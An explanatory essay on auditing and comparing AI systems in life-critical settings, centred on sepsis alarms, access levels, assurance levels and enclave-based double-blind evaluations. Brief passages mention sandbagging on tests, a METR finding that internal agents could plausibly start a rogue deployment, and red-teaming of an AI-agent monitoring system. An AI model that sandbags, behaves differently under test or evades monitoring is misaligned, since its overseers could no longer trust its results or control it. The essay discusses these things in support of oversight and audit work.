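# Auditability and comparability of AI systems in life-critical industries

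## Accountability in life-critical industries and the case for audit and comparison

Auditability and comparability are two conditions for holding anyone to account for an AI system. A system is auditable when its properties, and those of the organisation behind it, let a competent outsider reach a justified conclusion about it. Results from two systems are comparable when one can attribute a difference in the results to a difference between the systems. Both conditions matter most in life-critical industries, such as aviation, medicine, nuclear power and road transport, where a system's failure can directly kill or seriously injure people.

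A hospital that wants to buy a sepsis alarm needs both audit and comparison. Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It affects more than 48 million adults a year and kills about 11 million people, according to Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when sepsis looks likely.

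Suppose the hospital can buy either of two products, Alarm A and Alarm B. Each contains a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks and that many companies build on, and the two models come from different developers. The maker of Alarm A publishes an accuracy of 0.94 and the maker of Alarm B publishes 0.85. Both figures are AUROCs (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure. An AUROC is the chance that the software gives a higher risk score to a randomly picked patient with sepsis than to a randomly picked patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1, so Alarm A looks much better on the published figures.

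These two alarms are invented, but alarms of this type exist. Shashikumar and colleagues added Mixtral 8x7B, a general-purpose language model from Mistral AI, to an older sepsis program in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. The older program computes a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and similar data. The alarm goes off if the score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and the alarm goes off only if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In live use, the combined system caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, and 58.2% of its alerts were correct. The older program alone caught the same share of cases, but 25.1% of its alerts were correct. The team that built the system reported all of these figures.

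The developer, here Mistral AI, trains the model. The product maker builds the model into a product for a particular use, and the operator uses that product in its work. UC San Diego was both product maker and operator. The hospital choosing between Alarm A and Alarm B is only an operator, and it depends on what two other organisations choose to tell it.

### What accountability requires

People often use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which someone can be held to account. This section concerns the mechanism, which Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and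 pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because, without possible consequences, the actor is only handing over information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act. Bovens also argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, since publishing information does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. On this view, publishing the 0.94 figure on its website does not by itself make the maker of Alarm A accountable. Bovens was writing about European public officials, but the definition also fits a company that owes explanations to a regulator or a court.

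Several kinds of checks can support accountability. An evaluation tests what an AI system does or can do, for instance by running Alarm A on last year's patient records. In an audit, someone other than those who made the claims checks claims or conduct against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An auditor might use that test run as evidence, but would also ask who picked the records and whether the maker left out any results. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal or technical requirements. Sometimes the maker may carry it out alone; in other cases an outside body must, which in the European Union is called a notified body. Companies also run internal audits, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders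 rarely see the results and do not regard them as independent.

### The argument for audit and comparison

The case for both conditions rests on three premises:

1. Those who build or use a system that can kill owe an account of it to a body that can impose consequences.
2. An account is worth little unless that body can check it. Hence auditability.
3. Judging whether conduct was good enough takes a measure that applies to everyone. Hence comparability.

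Few people would dispute the duty to give an account, but there is often no forum to receive it. A patient with a fever does not choose the hospital's software and may not know that it exists. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced the first US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Its announcement, carried by Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, described earlier tools of this type as historically outside FDA oversight. The company has an obvious interest in that contrast, but if it is right, the main check on most sepsis alarms was the hospital that bought them. Yet health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction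 Model*.

The most widely used sepsis alarm, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, shows why developers' accuracy figures need to be checked. The alarm is a conventional statistical model, with no general-purpose model inside. Epic's information sheet for the first version gave an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at Michigan tested it on close to 40,000 hospitalisations and got 0.63, as the University of Michigan reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so its figure counted as successful predictions some cases that doctors had already noticed, although nobody had falsified anything. The Michigan team removed the scores of patients whose clinicians had acted before the alert, which they could not have done from the information sheet alone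 because it required the scores, the patient records and the times of treatment.

Even an investigation can leave the facts in dispute. Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals a generative AI product that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four major hospitals used it. The company advertised fewer than one severe "hallucination" (an invented statement) per 100,000. The state's attorney general found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but the company denied this. The 2024 settlement required clearer disclosure and imposed no fine.

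*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that making companies publish more is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors get deep, secure access to non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the point about confidentiality holds regardless, since a company cannot, for example, publish patient records.

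Comparing alarms also requires a common measure. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's alarm silently on 198,494 hospital visits and tested it against three established definitions of sepsis. It scored 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one public health authorities use for surveillance. The figures for Alarm A and Alarm B both come from these results, so they describe one product tested on one set of patients. The hospital's seemingly easy choice between the two alarms could therefore rest entirely on their makers' different definitions of sepsis.

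The method of counting can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.86 for the same Epic product when they scored each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant prediction, and 0.62 when they scored the predictions hour by hour. Summaries of the literature do not resolve such inconsistencies. The review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists five sepsis systems but gives an AUROC for only some of them. It reports that 32–36% of the San Diego system's alerts were correct, whereas Shashikumar and colleagues report 53–58%. The lower range matches their results for a variant with a simpler language-model step.

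*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard measures for each high-risk use, published in a register where buyers can compare products. It gives the example of self-driving cars, whose makers cite miles driven without a crash, although human drivers also have to cope with bad weather and difficult roads. It also draws on US employment law. A worker who challenges a discriminatory practice can defeat the employer's justification by naming a less harmful alternative, but seldom has information about alternatives. A family arguing that the hospital should have bought Alarm B would be in much the same position.

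This last premise does not apply to every case, since one can condemn a maker for hiding a known fault without comparing that maker to others. It applies to the harder and more common question of whether honest work was good enough. Even a regulator who preferred a fixed pass mark to a ranking would first have to settle on one definition of sepsis.

### Why checking and comparing are not enough

The Michigan result was public in 2021, and other hospitals published poor results too. Epic released a revised version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues found it better than the original at all four health systems they studied. Yet in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Outsiders had checked the original and compared it with its successor, but the case lacked the last element of Bovens's definition, a forum able and willing to make someone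 act.

A good measurement does not settle what is acceptable either. When Wong and colleagues set the revised alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. Whether that is worth the interruptions is a judgement about nurses' time and patients' lives, and some body needs the authority to make it. That body also has to know whose conduct it is judging, because the operator's settings matter as well as the maker's software. To catch 60% of cases, the alarm had to go off at a score that ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems.

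### Could liability and insurance replace inspection?

Strict liability is a serious alternative to requiring that someone be able to check a system. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, careless or not. If the maker of Alarm A had to pay for every death its product caused, it would have reason to find and fix its own faults, and no outsider would need to look inside. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems like blasting or keeping wild animals, which are traditionally subject to strict liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) stresses that advance checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in use. A liability rule has the advantage over inspection that it covers these harms without anyone having to list them first.

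Strict liability removes the need to show fault, but the family still has to show that the alarm caused the death, which is hard to prove because sepsis kills many patients who get prompt treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. If that effect is causal and compounds, and the alarm fails to sound and so delays treatment by five hours, the risk of death rises by a factor R = 1.04⁵, or about 1.22. The probability that the delay caused a particular death is then (R − 1)/R, or about 18%. Civil courts usually ask whether a cause is more likely than not, and the delay would have to reach about 18 hours to pass that test. If the alarm causes a five-hour delay for 1,000 patients, 9% of whom would have died even with prompt treatment, it adds roughly 20 deaths, yet no single family could prove its case on these numbers.

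A court could instead make the maker pay 18% of the damages for every death, but someone would have to estimate the 18% by comparing patients with and without a working alarm. Legislators can also shift the burden of proof onto the maker, as Grabowicz and colleagues say European proposals aim to do. The maker then needs evidence that its product was sound, and the court needs a way to test that evidence. This reply succeeds for software that advises on patients who are already ill, but it is weaker where the physical chain of events is easier to follow, as in many car crashes.

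Another objection to liability is that the firm may be unable to pay. An injurer without enough assets to compensate its victims is "judgment-proof", and any harm beyond what would bankrupt it costs it nothing more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. Premiums make the firm pay for expected losses in advance, but the insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against debts it will never pay. The objection therefore defeats liability on its own but is much weaker when insurance is compulsory, at least for harms small enough to insure. For larger harms, Noema recommends punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. A court would need to know how dangerous the conduct was to set them sensibly.

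Liability is partly meant to deter makers from taking dangerous risks, so it can prevent deaths even though compensation cannot reverse them. But courts learn from deaths that have already happened, while rules that apply before release can prevent some of them. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) finds this advantage in the scholarship on advance regulation. Liability also does little for safety research that would benefit every maker. A legal scholar who wants liability at the centre of AI governance concedes this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, explaining that liability deals with risks that firms impose on others and that shared knowledge is a different problem.

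An insurer has to tell a safe maker from a dangerous one before it can set a premium. Car insurers can use long records of claims, but no such record exists for rare deaths from software that changes every few months, so the insurer has to examine the product itself. Aashish Reddy, in a newsletter essay on AI liability, argues that underwriters would need standardised safety evaluations to distinguish between firms, which amounts to a need for comparability. An insurer that cannot see what its client does also invites moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this unless liability depends on verified safeguards.

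Insurers have responded in different ways to risks they struggle to assess. When they could not assess the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s, their concern helped make safeguards such as multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. With AI, many have withdrawn coverage instead. US state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 news report that CSIS cites in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Start-ups are trying to fill the gap, but an employee of one of them, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether third-party verification will turn into box-ticking.

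Liability and insurance are therefore better seen as a source of the consequences required by Bovens's definition than as a substitute for inspection. They work best when somebody can check the product, and they can pay for the checking, but they do not guarantee that anyone else learns the result. An insurer that inspected Alarm A and found it inadequate could raise the premium without disclosing why, and the hospital would still have only the figures 0.94 and 0.85 to guide its choice.

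## What makes an AI system auditable

Suppose the hospital can send an expert to check the maker's figure for Alarm A. Whether the expert can reach a conclusion depends largely on what the maker and its customers did beforehand. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes for developing, testing and maintaining it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. In practice, that capacity comes down to five conditions:

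1. Someone has made a claim definite enough to be false.
2. There are criteria for judging the claim.
3. The evidence that bears on the claim still exists.
4. The auditor has enough access to that evidence.
5. The auditor can establish that the system under examination is the one in use.

"Alarm A improves sepsis care" is too vague to audit because almost any result would fit it. An auditor could test the claim that "Alarm A goes off before treatment starts in at least 60% of sepsis cases among adult inpatients," since the alarm could fall short of 60%. If the maker claims nothing, a regulator or buyer can still set a standard and check whether the alarm meets it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify what a company says and to assess its practices against outside standards.

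An auditor needs criteria to check even the 60% claim. The auditor has to know which definition of sepsis to use, and someone has to decide whether 60% is good enough.

The evidence an auditor needs is easy to lose. A hospital that stores only the alerts cannot count the patients the alarm missed. The auditor needs the scores of all patients and a record of when treatment began. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

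Finally, the auditor has to examine the configuration that is actually in use. A configuration is everything around a model that shapes its behaviour, such as its instructions, filters, data sources, thresholds and version. If the maker demonstrates Alarm A on its own server with one threshold and the hospital runs it with another, the demonstration is weak evidence of how the alarm will perform on the hospital's patients.

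Someone usually has to create these conditions. Verma and colleagues cite Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable", in which people negotiate what will count as acceptable knowledge. One risk is that companies keep good records of whatever is easy to check, and auditors then check those things because the records are good.

### How auditability differs from transparency and explainability

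A system is transparent to the extent that information about its design, data and use is available. Epic's information sheet made its sepsis alarm more transparent, but outsiders still could not use it to check the accuracy figure. Publishing more information does not help an outsider if the one record they need is still missing.

Explainability means that people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. Suppose Alarm A displays "rising lactate, low blood pressure" next to each alert. The nurse has an explanation, but if the hospital deletes the scores every night, no auditor can find out how many cases the alarm missed. Interpretability usually refers to a more technical understanding of how the model's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers could work out how a model turns laboratory results into a risk score and still have no record of which version ran on the ward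 in March.

An AI system can be audited even if nobody can explain its outputs. Suppose the maker of Alarm A publishes nothing and nobody, including the maker, knows why the model gives one patient a higher score than another. An auditor can still establish whether the alarm caught 60% of cases if the hospital has kept the scores, outcomes and treatment times.

Explanations matter more when a maker makes a claim about why its system produces an output. For example, a maker might say that its alarm detects early sepsis rather than reacting to a doctor's order for a blood test. An auditor could test that claim with altered records, but knowing what the model relies on would make the work easier. It would also help the auditor judge how the alarm would perform on patients unlike any in the test records, for whom past performance is a poor guide.

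### What each kind of access can support

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees only the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries produce concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Querying works on any type of model, and an auditor can easily repeat it with new inputs.

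Black-box access is good for refuting claims. One invented drug allergy disproves a claim that a product never invents them. A well-chosen sample of patients can also support a claim about average performance on similar patients. But an auditor who fails to find a dangerous output may not have searched long enough or tried the right inputs. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but they match only if the auditor queries the configuration in use and the system does not behave differently under test. Some auditors look for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

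Grey-box access adds some of what happens between input and output, which can include intermediate scores, samples of logs, or the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. When the San Diego sepsis system misses a patient, a black-box auditor sees only that no alarm went off. An auditor who can also see the risk score and the language model's list of likely explanations can tell whether the older program scored the patient too low or the language model wrongly ruled out sepsis. Grey-box access can also support claims about a company's own testing, since the auditor can repeat a sample of the tests and see whether the company reported only the flattering ones. It does not support claims about logs that the auditor never saw.

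White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. An auditor with the weights can observe the model's internal activity or train it further to find out what abilities its safeguards hide. This helps test claims about the worst case, such as what a model could do if its filters failed. An auditor who also has the training records can check whether the maker trained the model on the same patients it later used for testing. But the weights contain no readable list of everything the model will do, and an auditor cannot learn from them how nurses respond to its alerts.

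Auditors can use documents and interviews to check claims about a maker's conduct. If a maker says that a physician approves every change to the alarm's threshold, the auditor can compare the written policy with the approval records and then ask staff what happens when a release is running late. These checks don't show whether the approved threshold is a good one.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. The best-known argument that they need more than query access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue that evaluators of general-purpose models need to understand the models' internals to uncover latent risks. Black-box access can still be the minimum, and how much more an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's accuracy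 figure without seeing the weights, but their hospital's records would not have been enough to check a claim that no Michigan patient was in the training data.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on the auditor's access and effort. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it.

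| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests, short attempts to provoke failures, interviews about governance | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, incident history, staff across several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, comparing decisions with policy, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
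| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models, training data, any process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams, including sites at short notice | Tamper-evident logs, physical tests of chips, attacks on the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

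A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Auditors first see the full safety case at AAL-2. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. It roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at higher levels.

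AAL-1 and AAL-2 are meant to catch mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A dishonest company can exploit these assumptions. Suppose it runs 20 systems, one of them dangerous. An auditor who picks five at random has a 25% chance of including the dangerous one, but if the company influences the choice, the chance could be zero.

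At AAL-3, the company no longer decides what the auditor sees. The auditor may examine any system and can use compute accounting, which compares the work the company's chips did with the projects it declared. Training a large model takes a lot of chip time, so a secret training run should show up as chip use that the declared projects don't explain. Because a company might also falsify the accounts, AAL-4 includes checks on the chips and monitoring tools, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing. Even then, someone could invent a method of evasion that the auditors had not anticipated.

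Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares AAL-1 to the external evaluations that AI companies already use. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but nobody appears to have rated a published audit at that level by December 2026.

The nearest candidate for an AAL-2 audit is a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR received non-public information about how the companies used these models internally, and calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. That access exceeds AAL-1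 in some respects. But METR had an assessment window of only one month for four companies, and it assessed only the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' intentions. An AAL-2 audit should last for months and look at company practices more broadly.

Other work covers parts of AAL-2. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Both exercises tested Anthropic's claims more deeply than querying a public product could, but neither was an audit of the whole company.

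### Auditing the wrong unit

An audit report can mislead its readers even if everything in it is correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating a part or a simplified version of something as if it were enough to judge the whole.

An auditor can make this error by examining the flagship model and missing a riskier one. Developers keep many versions of their models, including previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If Alarm A contains a cheaper variant that its developer adapted for medical customers, a favourable audit of the developer's main chatbot may be accurate but irrelevant to Alarm A. METR concluded from its pilot that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without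 human knowledge. An audit of only the public products would not have covered those internal agents.

A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. For example, a hospital might use an alarm that sounds only if a statistical program and a language model both suspect sepsis. Tested separately, each misses 10% of cases, which is within the hospital's limit of 15%. If they miss the same patients, the combined alarm also misses 10%. If they miss entirely different patients, it misses 20%. The two miss rates alone don't show how much the misses overlap, so the auditor has to test the combined alarm or match the separate results patient by patient.

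The interactions between a general-purpose model and the software around it are harder to list in full. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary conversation may still contribute to harm when other software splits the task into many harmless-looking steps. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since good controls may make a product safe even when the model inside it has worrying abilities.

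An audit can go out of date when someone changes a filter or threshold, even if the model stays the same. A company's public service may also be secure while its model weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that it is best to audit the company as a whole. This makes sense for risks such as theft or secret training runs, which an examination of one product would miss, but a hospital needs more than a company-level audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk uses also need their own assessments. They add that when a company builds on someone else's model, an audit of that company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

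The hospital therefore needs evidence of how the particular product performs with the hospital's own patients, equipment and settings. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes research in which an AI model for brain tumours was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. The second institution could not have known which figure to expect even from an impeccable audit of the developer.

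### Confidentiality and its remedies

Companies have good reasons to limit access to their models. The weights can represent an enormous investment, and a thief could misuse them. Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because questions a developer sees may end up in the training data of its next model, and the test would then lose its value. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has focused on protecting developers and neglected evaluators, which makes it harder to trust the evaluators' independence or results. In medicine, audits must also protect the patients whose records the auditor needs.

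The simplest ways to protect confidential information during an audit come from other industries. Auditors can read sensitive documents on the company's premises or on a monitored device that the company issues. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", small groups who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm can similarly let two specialists see the training records while the rest of the team sees only their conclusions. Contracts can also impose penalties for leaks.

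These arrangements are available now, though they mainly protect the company. Readers also have to trust that the published version omits nothing important. METR dealt with this in its pilot by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow, so that companies with the most to hide can't use confidentiality as an excuse.

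A newer remedy uses cryptography to protect both sides. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special privilege.
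2. The chip produces a hash of the software in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. This check is called attestation.
4. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and each reviews the other's code. They may black out trade secrets if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
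5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

A software fingerprint, or hash, is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hash. The parties also have to trust the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret.

The method has advanced quickly from a demonstration to a working pilot. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an early version with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. In August 2026, Google let two outside organisations test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the first such test with confidential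 assets on both sides. Its publisher, OpenMined, is the non-profit that wrote the software used to coordinate the test.

One evaluator was the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The other was AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* explains that it does not aim to become the auditor itself. AVERI used previously unseen questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

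*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot as ending the choice between exposing the test questions and exposing the model's weights. That was the goal, but the pilot's protection was incomplete. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds, and Google both signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves are supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested.

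Attestation establishes what software ran inside the enclave. Establishing that Google's customers receive the same model would take a separate comparison. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "statistical signatures" for this, where an auditor checks whether the outputs of the two models have the same statistical pattern.

The pilot also produced no public verdict. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini was published. A hospital considering a product based on that model would have learned that secure testing is possible, but not how the model performed.

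Computing power is no longer the main constraint, at least for small models. The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. But the pilot ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the protection does not yet extend to them.

Medical researchers already use the same approach with patient records. MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, now runs in enclaves on Google's cloud, where the hospital does not see the model's code and the developer does not see the scans. Researchers are using it in the brain tumour research in which one model's accuracy fell from 95% to 63% between institutions. A buyer of Alarm A would learn more from a test like this on its own patients than from a visit to the maker's offices.

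### Two hard cases

Open-weight models seem ideal for auditors because anyone can download their weights. Mixtral 8x7B, the language model in the San Diego sepsis system, is open-weight, although Mistral AI did not publish its training data. Anyone can examine its internals, retrain it or test it on as many patients as they like, so access is hardly an obstacle to checking claims about its behaviour. The operator can also show that it runs the published version by comparing the hash of its copy with that of the original.

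Outsiders can sometimes disprove a claim about a model's training by examining the model alone, such as a product maker's claim that the model was not trained on the patient notes used to test it. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 language models. If the same methods find nothing, however, the data may still have leaked without leaving a detectable trace. An auditor cannot confirm the claim without training records, and training a new model with better records would not show how the old one was trained.

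The same model can therefore be auditable for one claim and not for another, so the question of whether an AI system is auditable is incomplete unless it names the claim. This is also why "open" is a poor substitute for "auditable" in a purchasing contract.

Now suppose a hospital keeps a record of every score, alert, software version and staff response for Alarm A, and lets an auditor see them all, but nobody has agreed on a definition of sepsis or on how many missed cases are acceptable. The auditor can establish facts, for instance that the alarm went off at 3:10 and a nurse dismissed it at 3:12, but has no basis for concluding that the alarm passed or failed.

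The auditor could fall back on the maker's own policy as the criterion. This would show whether the maker keeps its promises, but it would favor makers that promise little. A maker whose policy allows its alarm to miss 50% of cases would pass more easily than one whose policy allows 20%, even if the two alarms performed identically.

A fully logged system with no agreed criteria is still easier to audit than a model without training records, because people can agree on criteria later and apply them to the old logs. But if they see the results first, they could choose criteria that produce the score they want. For example, the score of a sepsis alarm like Epic's depends on how sepsis is defined.

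## What makes two AI systems comparable

The published figures for Alarm A and Alarm B, 0.94 and 0.85, differ only because they use different definitions of sepsis. Even if an auditor confirmed that both figures were correct, the hospital could not use them to choose between the alarms.

Two results are comparable if they meet five conditions. They must measure the same quantity, under the same test conditions, with the same scoring. Each must have a stated uncertainty, and both must be relevant to the same use.

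For a sepsis alarm, the quantity being measured depends on how sepsis is defined, and the test conditions include the alarm's configuration and the patients. Using the definition most common in research, Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.89 for Epic's revised alarm across all hospital visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Including many patients who are easy to rule out can raise an alarm's score without improving its ability to detect sepsis among the seriously ill.

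A change in scoring can reverse the order of two results. Wong and colleagues scored the same alarm in several ways at four US health systems. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUROC was higher at Emory Healthcare than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.90 versus 0.85). When they counted every prediction over the whole stay, it was higher at Oregon (0.79 versus 0.76).

Relevance is a separate condition because two results can meet all the others and still be of little use to a hospital. Dutta and colleagues measured how well the alarm predicted sepsis within the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that wants an alarm for its intensive care unit therefore learns little from two tests in emergency departments, even if they are perfectly matched.

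### Comparability, uniformity and ranking

Investors have a similar problem to the hospital's, since they choose between companies partly on figures that the companies produce themselves. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for US companies, defines comparability in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) as the characteristic that enables users to identify and understand similarities and differences among items. The framework treats consistency, the use of the same methods for the same items, as a means to that goal. It also distinguishes comparability from uniformity: "like things must look alike and different things must look different."

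The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets accounting rules for companies in many countries. *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper for one of its meetings, uses two airlines to illustrate the danger of uniformity. Both may list "aircraft" among their assets, but one flies freight over long distances and the other flies passengers over short ones. An aircraft's use affects how quickly it loses value, so a reader who sees only the shared label will miss this difference.

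A rule that every hospital must set Epic's sepsis alarm to go off at a score of 30 would be misleadingly uniform. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied so widely that a score of 30 would catch well under 60% of cases at one health system and more than 60% at another. Wong and colleagues instead held the share of cases caught constant and let the score vary, which made the number of false alarms comparable.

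Comparable results do not always produce a ranking. Suppose two sepsis alarms run on the same patients. Alarm A catches 80% of sepsis cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other patients, while Alarm B catches 70% and gives a false alarm for 5%. The hospital can compare these rates directly, but which alarm is better depends on how it weighs missed cases against the time nurses spend on false alarms. Conversely, incomparable results can still be ranked, and the resulting table will look as authoritative as a sound one.

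### What measurement science adds

Two laboratories can follow the same written instructions and still get different results, for example because one laboratory's instrument reads high. Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with this by tying results to a shared reference. In the field's international vocabulary, *metrological comparability of measurement results*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), applies "comparable" to results for the same kind of quantity that are traceable to the same reference. Its example is that the distance from the Earth to the Moon is comparable with the distance from Paris to London if both measurements trace back to the metre.

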